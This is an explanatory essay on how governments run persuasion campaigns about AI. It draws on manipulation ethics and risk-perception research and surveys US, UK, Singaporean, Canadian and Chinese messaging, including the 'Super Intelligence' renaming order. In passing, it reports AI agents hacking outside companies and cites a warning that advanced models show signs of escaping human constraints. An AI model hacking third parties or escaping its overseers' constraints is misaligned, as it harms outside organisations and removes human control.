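# Government Persuasion Campaigns about AI and the Risk of Biasing Risk Perception

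## What is a government persuasion campaign?

A government persuasion campaign is organised, repeated messaging that a state uses to try to move public attitudes or behaviour in a direction it has already chosen. Vaccination posters and television advertisements against drink-driving are familiar examples. Governments now run such campaigns about artificial intelligence (AI), the computer systems that write text and software, make predictions and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Some officials want citizens to worry less about AI, others want them to use it more, and a few want them to worry more.

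People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and in a democracy the public has a say in what to do about it. Official messages can help citizens judge the danger, but they can also push that judgement away from what the evidence supports, sometimes without saying anything false. Telling which effect a message has requires some distinctions that people don't usually make in everyday speech.

### Information, persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

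Public information is official communication that lets people judge for themselves, whatever they decide. For example, a transport ministry that publishes the full accident record of self-driving taxis has done its job whether or not people then ride in them. The ministry is persuading if it wants people to make a particular choice and communicates to bring that about. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what officials would count as failure. If people understood the information but still chose not to ride, and the ministry responded by looking for a better slogan, it was persuading.

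Persuasion is not wrong in itself, since it includes giving someone good reasons. Manipulation works by getting around a person's judgement or exploiting it instead of giving reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on a more precise definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most of the proposed definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Hardly any real tactic bypasses reason, though subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, and defining it as pressure leaves out misdirection.

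*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses two tests that are more useful for official messages, both from political theorists. Robert Goodin asks whether the influence is deceptive and whether it runs against what its targets would otherwise have chosen. Keith Dowding asks whether persuaders offer the same grounds that convinced them. If the message stirs up a feeling, the persuaders must share that feeling for the same reason. A minister who frightens voters with a danger the minister does not fear fails Dowding's test. Noggle notes that this test is hard to apply when dozens of people write one campaign, because it is unclear whose beliefs count. For a ministry, a rough solution is to compare the message with the briefing its own officials used to make their decision.

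Propaganda is the manipulation of a whole public through an organised campaign. Some people use the word for any one-sided official messaging, even if it is honest, but that definition would include every road-safety poster, and calling something propaganda would no longer imply that it is objectionable.

### Four cases

Suppose a health ministry wants patients to accept an AI system that reads X-rays. In its leaflet, the ministry accurately reports that the system finds more tumours than doctors did alone and cuts the wait for results from weeks to days, but it leaves out that the system also leads to more healthy people being sent for biopsies.

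Leaving out the biopsies does not by itself make the leaflet manipulative, because every leaflet has to select. Noggle observes that even accurate nutrition labels may steer shoppers towards health and away from taste. But he also argues that unavoidable influence does not excuse deliberate influence. Passengers in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle anyone to shove a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Whether the leaflet is manipulative therefore depends on why the biopsies are missing. If the writer ran out of room, the leaflet is poor information. If officials weighed the biopsies before they bought the system, then kept quiet because patients might refuse, the leaflet is manipulative even if every sentence in it is true, because they withheld something that mattered to their own decision.

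A seat-belt advertisement that frightens viewers is usually not manipulative. It might show a crash in slow motion and then an empty chair at a family's table, which teaches viewers no new facts and is plainly meant to scare them. Noggle thinks it is a mistake to call government warnings about smoking or texting while driving manipulative merely because they instil a healthy level of fear. The same applies to seat belts, because the fear fits the danger and the people who made the advertisement presumably wear seat belts for the reason they give.

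A campaign can be open about its aim and still be manipulative. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign broadcast the "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts daisy petals just before a nuclear explosion, to suggest that his opponent Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. Its aim was obvious, but scholars still often cite it as manipulation. Unlike the seat-belt film, it aroused fear well beyond what the evidence supported. A ministry can use crash statistics to judge roughly how frightened drivers ought to be. There are no comparable statistics for the worst things AI might do, so it is harder to check whether an emotional campaign about them overstates or understates the danger.

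The third case is an official change of name. In September 2026, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the legal definition stayed the same (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). A new name for an unchanged thing gives nobody a reason to believe anything new about it, but it does change what people associate with it. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues suggested in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that adding or deleting symbols might be the most powerful single way to strengthen or weaken a message about risk.

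Renaming is the least settled of the four cases. Whether it counts as manipulation seems to depend on when one asks. Under an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. When a new name is announced, the change is public and opponents can criticize it. Ten years later, someone filling in a form does not notice that anybody chose the word. Renaming starts as open persuasion and becomes more like manipulation as people forget it happened.

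There is a precedent for a ministry secretly paying an influencer. In the early 2000s the US Department of Education hired the commentator Armstrong Williams to talk regularly about the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal school-reform law. The contract was worth $240,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GAO Faults Faked Reports*. The department also paid a public relations firm, Ketchum, $135,272 for a video made to look like television news, whose narrator signed off as if she were a reporter in Washington. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, decided in *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) that the department had bought "covert propaganda" and had no funds it could legally spend on it.

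Education Week (2005) reported that the GAO objected to agencies hiding their part in a news segment because this leads viewers to believe that the broadcaster made it. The GAO could make this objection without finding that anyone had lied about the schools law. It did not object in this way to another Ketchum contract, under which the firm rated how favourably newspaper reporters wrote about the law. Some people may dislike that contract, but it did not involve presenting anything to an audience.

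Hiding the source matters because people judge a message and its sender together. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of a press release from the nuclear industry, which people may believe much less than a message from an independent scientist. A secret payment prevents people from taking the sender into account. This would happen if a technology ministry secretly paid a popular video-maker to praise AI, even if every sentence in the video were accurate. If the video visibly named the ministry as its sponsor, it would be ordinary persuasion.

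### Reassurance, adoption and warning

Campaigns about AI also differ in the direction they push.

- A reassurance campaign tries to lower the public's sense of danger. An invented slogan: "Tested, supervised, safe: AI you can rely on."
- An adoption campaign tries to get people to use or accept the technology. "Let AI do the paperwork."
- A warning campaign tries to raise the sense of danger. "That voice on the phone may not be your daughter."

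A campaign can be honest or manipulative whether it warns, reassures or promotes adoption. These directions also overlap. The paperwork slogan does not mention risk, but people who use a tool every day without mishap tend to stop thinking of it as dangerous, so promoting adoption can reassure people more effectively than telling them the tool is safe. One government can also run all three kinds of campaign at once. Its police might warn about cloned voices in the same month that its economics ministry urges small firms to start using AI.

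### Dread and unfamiliarity

All three kinds of campaign act on risk perception, which is people's judgement of how likely and how bad a harm is, including how it feels to them. Much of what researchers know about risk perception goes back to the psychologist Paul Slovic, who summed up a decade of experiments in his 1987 *Science* article *Perception of Risk*.

One of the studies behind it was *Rating the Risks*, by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of the Active Club (a civic organisation) and risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scaled the others from there, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts ranked it far lower.

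Lay people's mistakes about death tolls explained only a small part of the difference between their risk ratings and the experts'. Expert ratings followed the best estimates of annual deaths so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk as little more than the number of deaths. Lay ratings followed those estimates only moderately. Both groups also scored the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people face the hazard voluntarily and whether they can control it. Lay risk ratings were closely related to how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely they thought a mishap was to kill. Expert risk ratings were not related to any of the nine.

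Many of the qualities were correlated, so the researchers could reduce them to two factors, which Slovic's 1987 article describes as dread and unfamiliarity. A dreaded hazard feels uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal. An unfamiliar one is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the state to regulate it.

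When asked to imagine a disastrous year for nuclear power, more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. Some of this difference was public error, but the official estimate also rested on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

Technical analysts usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that measure, a hazard that kills 100 people every year equals one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million, since both come to 100 expected deaths a year. Most people do not regard the two as equal, and it isn't obvious that they should. Kasperson and colleagues accepted that experts and the public disagree about risk partly because the public has legitimate concerns that the technical definition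 leaves out.

Officials can use a campaign to change how risky AI seems without changing anyone's estimate of the harm. A message about humans staying in charge aims to reduce dread, and one about AI as an ordinary office tool aims to make it seem more familiar.

### Amplification and attenuation

Risk perception depends on more than individual psychology, because most people learn about most hazards from others. Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework for this process, called the social amplification of risk. In this framework, news of a hazard passes through "stations", including scientists, the media, activists, friends and public agencies. Each station filters the news, strengthens some parts, weakens others and passes on a new version. People then respond, for example by protesting or refusing to buy a product, and their responses have further effects.

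The leading example in "The Social Amplification of Risk" is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The paper judged that the radiation released was unlikely to kill anyone. The accident still devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter rules and hardened opposition to nuclear power well beyond the United States. The paper attributes these effects partly to the volume of information about the accident, how much experts disputed it, how dramatic it was and the associations of the words used.

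The less noticed half of the framework is attenuation, in which people worry too little about a real hazard. Kasperson and colleagues listed as examples indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and the highly carcinogenic aflatoxins found in peanut butter. People need some attenuation, since nobody could get through the day while attending to every risk, but it may also lead them to fail to protect themselves from the risks that matter.

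A government agency can draw attention to some sources of a risk while leaving out others. In 1984 the public was intensely worried about ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain, getting into food and groundwater. The US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also putting a significant amount of the chemical into the air. The public therefore heard about cancer from contaminated food and water but nothing about the air. Regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it should oversee, is one way such omissions could come to favour companies.

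Official reassurance can also backfire. Kasperson and colleagues gave the example of regulators announcing that a contaminant in the water supply poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Residents may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people who will be harmed.

The framework makes it hard to call a perception of risk biased, because Kasperson and colleagues denied that a "true" risk can be separated from a socially "distorted" one. Yet they also called radon a well-documented hazard and warned of underestimating such hazards, which requires some standard for judging perceptions. What the available evidence supports is a more modest standard than "true" risk, but it is enough to say that a public fears radon too little. Any test of whether a campaign is biased will need a similar standard.

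### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Most official lists of AI harms consist mainly of everyday ones, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the displacement of workers. All of these appear in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, issued in October 2023 and since revoked. Everyday harms, including simple errors by AI systems, happen often enough for officials to count them, compensate victims and correct the cause. A catastrophe would have no earlier cases to count, and there might be no chance to correct the cause afterward. Some people in the industry take the risk seriously. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control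 if AI systems improve themselves without constraint. In theory, such a danger has all the qualities that produce dread. Public concern about it may still weaken easily, because daily experience with a helpful chatbot is reassuring, even though it is very weak evidence about whether people could control a far more capable system. Even an honest warning campaign can weaken concern further, since a government that gives sound advice but warns only about cloned voices and fake invoices may leave people thinking that fraud is the worst AI could do.

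## What are governments telling the public about AI?

Governments that talk to their citizens about AI mostly encourage them to use it. Britain, Singapore, Canada and China all do this. In September 2026, the US president began telling Americans that the worst fears about AI are a hoax. Police forces and consumer agencies often warn about AI, but mainly about fraud and faked voices. Official warnings that people might lose control of AI are much rarer, though one came recently from China.

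Governments communicate about AI through paid campaigns, official statements and literacy programmes. Paid campaigns, in which a government buys advertising or hires an agency, leave contracts and budgets that auditors can inspect. Official statements, such as speeches, social media posts and instructions to civil servants, may cost almost nothing and get their influence from the speaker's position. Literacy programmes teach people what AI is and how to use it. They can be public information or adoption campaigns, depending on what their organisers would count as failure.

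### Trump's "hoax" posts

In early September 2026, AI company heads Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk warned the public about catastrophic AI risk and called for slower development. They spoke after a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked outside companies.

President Trump responded to warnings about AI on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy" against America and his legacy, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. He grouped fear of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, all of which he calls hoaxes. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".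 The same day, he phoned in to a technology conference in Los Angeles during an on-stage interview with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

That same week, an account named for the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Effective altruism is a movement, founded by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and time can do the most good. Many members first worked on causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, and some later turned to AI safety, often by taking jobs at the leading AI companies.

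Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

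The following week, a memo began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its writer was an outside political adviser to Trump. The adviser portrayed effective altruists as putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and named Amodei as one of the movement's builders. Amodei denies being a member, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from it.

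This messaging is a reassurance campaign made up of official statements. Gold (2026) called it a campaign within days of the first posts, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, and Forlini remarked that the administration, which rarely speaks with one voice on AI, was doing so about effective altruism. It is less clear how tightly the messaging was coordinated. The memo is the best sign of planning, but it came from outside the White House staff and went to officials, not to the public. Social media posts also need no advertising budget, so the campaign leaves a much smaller paper trail than a contract with an advertising agency would.

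Trump's posts directed attention to the motives of the people giving the warnings and to the downsides of slowing down. Neither is relevant to whether people could keep an advanced AI system under control. The Pentagon slogan affects how the public sees the people giving the warnings and contains no claim about AI. A reader who comes to see AI safety researchers as un-American may discount their warnings without considering them.

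### The administration's reasons

The administration's first reason is the race with China. It says the United States is ahead, and Trump argued in September that the country would lose its lead if it slowed down at all. If the country that leads in AI gains a lasting military and economic advantage, a public frightened into demanding a pause could seriously harm the United States.

The second reason is money. AI companies are paying for data centres, chip factories and power plants across the country, and the rise in AI shares has supported the American stock market. According to Forlini, the administration worries that any slowdown in AI development could bring the market down. Trump has also made the investment case to the states, writing on 6 November that he would work with the many states that wanted to become "RICH" from Super Intelligence, his new name for AI.

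The administration also believes that people with an agenda manufactured the fear. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, attributes it to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. In September Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated operation, linked to the elections and to growing competition from open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run). Some of Trump's opponents share part of this view. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and dismissed the movement's claims about AI safety.

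The first two reasons explain why an administration would want a calmer public. They would be just as strong if the danger were real, so they are not evidence that it is a hoax. Only the charge of manufactured fear bears on whether the warnings are true, and that charge is harder to believe given who issued the warnings in September. Altman and Musk run companies that stand to lose from a slowdown. Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own businesses. He found this suspicious, but executives who believed their own warnings would do the same. Sacks's side can reply that strict rules might hurt open-source rivals more than the big companies, and that would need to be checked against the proposed rules.

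Trump has since sounded less absolute. On CBS's *60 Minutes* on 8 November, he said he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not put the country in a "deep second position". On 4 December, he praised the technology's new name and added that it "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He had also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September, the same day as the order that changed the name.

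### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

Trump's proposal to call AI "super intelligence" became US agency policy in about a week. He proposed the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, and that the order cites no other consultation.

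The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs every executive department and agency to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies.

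The order has limits. The next day, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that agencies must comply only as far as the law permits and do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to submit draft legislation on a federal definition of "super intelligence", including possible changes to references to AI in existing laws. Agencies had no deadline for switching terms, so one that still wrote "AI" in October had not broken the order.

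The White House argued that the name "artificial intelligence" suggests tools that merely copy human thinking, and that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the computer scientist John McCarthy used the name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop. This is a reasonable point about the strongest models, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That definition includes systems as simple as email spam filters, so the new name is less accurate than the old one for most of what it covers.

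The White House instructed agencies to use the new name to reflect the technology's "limitless opportunities" for Americans, which makes the renaming part of a campaign to promote adoption. AI companies already used the same word for a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds, so the renaming also makes warnings about such a system harder to phrase.

### How far agencies and others have followed

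The US government's switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" (SI) spread unevenly across its websites. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on a small website that tracks public statements, records repeated checks of government pages. On 2 October, AI.gov, the government's main site on the subject, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, its title was "SI.gov | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" and "AI" appeared nowhere on the page. The White House menu had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", but one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

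The State Department extended the rule in October. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) described an internal cable that applied the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

Even so, Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in use in early December. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an agreement on the AI supply chain, introduces it as the department's main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Some of these uses of "AI" remain because the order exempts older material or because scientists had already named their projects.

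The White House has been less careful about applying the new name to earlier policies. Its fact sheet for the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026 and to the Biden administration's "SI policies", though both predate the government's first use of the name by six months or more. This could mislead readers who search official records for what earlier administrations did about AI.

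Trump then posted that people who keep using the old term are "THE ENEMY", as Kyrylenko (2026) reported on 9 October in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*. Kyrylenko, who writes for the right-wing American magazine The New American, objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights. The order binds only the executive branch, so the post put pressure on newspapers, companies and ordinary people to stop saying "AI" even though they remain free to do so.

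On 27 October Trump asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch from the term "AI" and promised to ban it in "all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the ban would apply beyond the federal government.

Others have responded according to their politics and interests. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 30 September for state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said on 1 December that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near actual superintelligence. Some business leaders adopted the name voluntarily. Michael Dell used it in a product post the day after the order, and Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" two days later.

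### Warnings, lessons and a Senate bill

Other parts of the US government warn about AI, though about different dangers. In December 2024 the FBI issued a public notice that criminals were using AI to write convincing messages and clone relatives' voices, and advised families to agree on a secret word to check who is calling. This is a small warning campaign run through official statements. Americans who follow both the FBI and the president are therefore warned about AI scams but told that the idea of AI taking over is a hoax.

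The US government also runs AI literacy programmes. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education for young people, which created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students. The White House has since promoted a children's competition under the Super Intelligence name. Teaching children to use AI can be good public information, but this effort encourages adoption, because its sponsors want a generation of skilled users and have already told the public that the gravest warnings are false.

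A Senate bill would take a more balanced approach. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced S.1699, the Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, in May 2025. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to run a national campaign about AI's benefits, its risks and how common it is in daily life. Its sponsors also wanted the campaign to cover people's legal rights and ways to recognise AI-generated media.

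S.1699 would create a true government campaign, but its stated purpose is closer to public information than to persuasion because it does not specify what attitude Americans should adopt. The campaign's content would depend largely on the secretary, since the phrase "risks relating to" AI could cover fake invoices or loss of human control. A secretary serving a president who calls loss of control a hoax would have an obvious reason to focus on risks like fake invoices.

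### Britain, Singapore and Canada

Britain's government promotes AI without ridiculing those who worry about it. It wants the country to adopt AI faster than the rest of the G7, and it treats public confidence as necessary for that. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, asked ministers to protect citizens from the most significant risks and to build public trust. The government also regularly surveys public attitudes to data and AI, so it can track whether confidence rises.

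Much of the messaging comes through training. In June 2025 UK ministers announced TechFirst, a £187 million programme to teach digital and AI skills, largely in schools. They also agreed with technology companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030, and in January 2026 they raised the goal to 10 million and offered free short courses to every adult. Although these are literacy programmes, their purpose is to promote adoption, since their targets count people who learn to use AI at work and there is no target for people who can explain when not to use it.

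A government can raise confidence by making AI safer or by making people feel that it is safe, and a survey of confidence does not show which of these happened. Britain does some work to make AI safer. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and publishes many of the results, which is public information in the strict sense. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it to emphasise crime and national security. Unlike Trump's order, the renaming came with a change in the body's stated work.

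Singapore promotes AI adoption more through publicly funded incentives than through slogans. In the February 2026 budget, the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered six months' free use of premium AI tools to citizens who take selected AI courses, and gave companies larger tax deductions for spending on AI.

Singapore also warns the public about AI scams, and in March 2025 its police, central bank and cyber security agency jointly described one in which criminals used AI to imitate company executives on video calls. The country's National Library Board teaches people to check where information comes from, and has extended those lessons to AI-generated material. The library programme is the clearest case of public information in this group, since it teaches a skill people can apply to any message, including the government's own.

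In 2020, an advisory council to the Canadian government set up a public awareness working group, which ran a national survey and online workshops before recommending ways to improve public understanding of AI. In June 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited. His statement aimed to encourage adoption. Canada's cyber security agency also runs Get Cyber Safe, a long-standing campaign that warns the public about everyday online threats such as phishing.

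### China

China's leaders have promoted AI at least as energetically as Trump has. In January 2025, state television's New Year gala, one of the most widely watched programmes in the world, featured dancing humanoid robots. That August the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which set a goal of having AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Beijing's schools began teaching at least eight hours of AI a year in September. The robots were entertainment, the plan is an official statement and the lessons are a literacy programme, but all of them encourage people to accept AI as a normal part of life.

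Chinese authorities also warn about specific dangers. In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on social media that false or malicious training data could corrupt AI systems. Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated text, pictures, audio and video. These labels are useful because they give people information when they need it, without prescribing how to feel about it.

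In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

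The essay is a step toward a warning campaign but does not amount to one by itself. Qiushi's main readers are Party officials, who look to it for the leadership's current thinking, and far fewer people will read the essay than watched the robots dance. If newspapers, schools and television repeat its warning to the general public, China will have started a kind of campaign that no other large government has tried. If they do not, the public will keep hearing mostly about AI's benefits, and the warning will reach mainly officials.

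## Why might a government try to change attitudes to AI?

The Trump administration's reasons for wanting a calm public do not show that citizens would benefit from being calmer. Four better arguments are based on what a government owes its citizens. They support different kinds of campaign, two of which could push public attitudes in opposite directions.

### Unfounded fear costs people real benefits

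1. AI can bring people large benefits, such as earlier diagnosis of disease.
2. Some people turn down these benefits because they fear harms that the evidence does not support.
3. A government should help citizens avoid costly mistakes if it can do so without forcing them.

Therefore a government should try to correct the fear.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, made a version of this case in *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, September 2025). The institute and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults in May and June that year. Ipsos picked people at random and gave devices and data to those without internet access. Among people in work, 56% of those who had not used generative AI in the past year saw AI as a risk to society, against 26% of those who used it at work every week. Weekly users were still 20% more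 likely to see AI as an opportunity after the analysts allowed for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. The most commonly named barrier to using AI, cited by 38%, was a lack of trust in what it produces.

Gilbert and Zandermann conclude that government has "a legitimate role in moving public opinion towards beneficial technologies", as it did with vaccines. They want government to build "justified trust", meaning trust that AI has earned. This requires that people have confidence in the intentions of those who deploy AI and that the systems work reliably. They say marketing alone cannot produce this trust, so departments should test each system in real conditions and publish both what failed and what worked.

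The survey does not show that the fear is unfounded. People who already like AI may be more likely to use it, and the paper's appendix warns against treating the results as evidence of any policy's effects. People also do not always become more comfortable with AI as they become more familiar with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Yet the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the last year, and it reached 47% among adults under 30. Gilbert and Zandermann themselves call distrust of AI's output rational, because AI often performs worse in practice than claims based on laboratory tests suggest. Their own examples show how easily promotion can go beyond the evidence. One of the British successes they want ministers to celebrate is Babylon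 Health, a digital health company that had collapsed in 2023.

The argument can still succeed for particular uses. If a hospital has tested a system that reads scans and found that it catches more cancers with an acceptable number of false alarms, a patient who refuses it because of a mistaken belief loses a real benefit. Telling that patient about the test is helpful. It does not justify reassuring people about AI in general, though the two are easy to confuse. In Margetts and Mökander's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (2025), which publicised the paper, the institute's Jakob Mökander said that people want "reassurance that the technology is safe to use". Whether it is safe depends on the system and the danger in question.

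### A state owes its citizens accurate information

1. People have to make decisions about AI at work, at home and at the ballot box.
2. They decide worse when their information is false or missing.
3. A democratic state owes its citizens the information they need to take part in governing.

Therefore the state should publish accurate information about AI and answer falsehoods.

Researchers at the University of Sheffield, led by Susan Oman, have tested one form this might take in a pilot called "Let's Talk AI". According to the University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches*, the team held workshops in Plymouth, Sheffield and the Morecambe Bay area between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked residents what they wanted to know about AI and how they wanted to find out. People asked for characters and stories rather than webinars or reports, so the artist Kitty McEwan drew webtoons,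 which are comics made for scrolling on a phone. The first three cover AI in the media, in everyday life and in schools. They appeared at bus stops. Margaret Colling, a retired librarian who helped to lead the campaign, suggested this because people read while they wait.

The pilot is a university project, though a public research council paid for it and the Government Office for Science advised on it. Its makers want the government to run a national version. Oman told the University of Sheffield that official AI training focuses on workers and schools, leaving out people such as a grandparent trying to spot scam emails.

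In *Councils can't deliver better public understanding of AI without resource*, Oman also criticised the deficit model, which assumes that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and that teaching them will win them over. Let's Talk AI counts as public information because a resident can read the comics and decide to avoid AI without defeating its purpose.

If governments have a duty to correct false claims about AI, the officials in power will decide which claims are false, and they may have an adoption target to meet. Citizens may reasonably doubt whether to trust their judgment. Trump, for example, presents his "hoax" posts as an answer to a falsehood. Many people are already wary. Only 40% of UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, according to *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025).

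A government can answer much of this objection by rebutting claims only where the evidence is clear. For example, it can safely tell people that criminals can fake a relative's voice. On disputed questions, it can report who disagrees and why. It can also pay for information without writing it, as in the Sheffield pilot. But a campaign that starts from people's own questions will tend to miss dangers that few people know enough to ask about.

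### Official silence leaves the field to paid persuaders

1. Companies and advocacy groups already pay to shape what people think about AI.
2. They tend to leave out facts that do not suit them.
3. Few others have enough money to supply those facts.

Therefore the state should make sure that someone does.

In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, Laroia and Slaiman (2026) argue for a public education campaign because technology companies have billions to spend on marketing and little financial reason to tell customers to be sceptical. Both had advised leaders of the US Federal Trade Commission. They propose funding the campaign with money that companies pay when state attorneys general win or settle lawsuits. Victims would get their share first, and part of the rest would go into a "Digital Resilience Fund". Without such a plan, the money goes into the general budget. Facebook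 paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, and the law did not allow the commission to spend any of it on teaching consumers about privacy.

Laroia and Slaiman's model is "truth", an American anti-smoking campaign aimed at teenagers. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states and agreed to fund a non-profit foundation, which made the advertisements. In one, young people stood outside a tobacco company's headquarters with an enormous shredder and offered to destroy its embarrassing documents. The settlement allowed the foundation to advertise only about addiction, health effects and social costs, and banned personal attacks and "vilification". The tobacco company Lorillard complained that the advertisements broke this rule. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that they did not, but confirmed that tobacco companies could sue the foundation for breaking the settlement's terms.

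Researchers disagree about how much smoking the campaign prevented. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites an estimate that it kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years. In *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021) found no sign that heavier exposure at 18 made people less likely to take up smoking over the next year or two. Leaving prevention to the tobacco industry looked worse, however. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) found that young people who remembered the industry's campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", became more inclined to smoke soon, though not measurably more likely to start.

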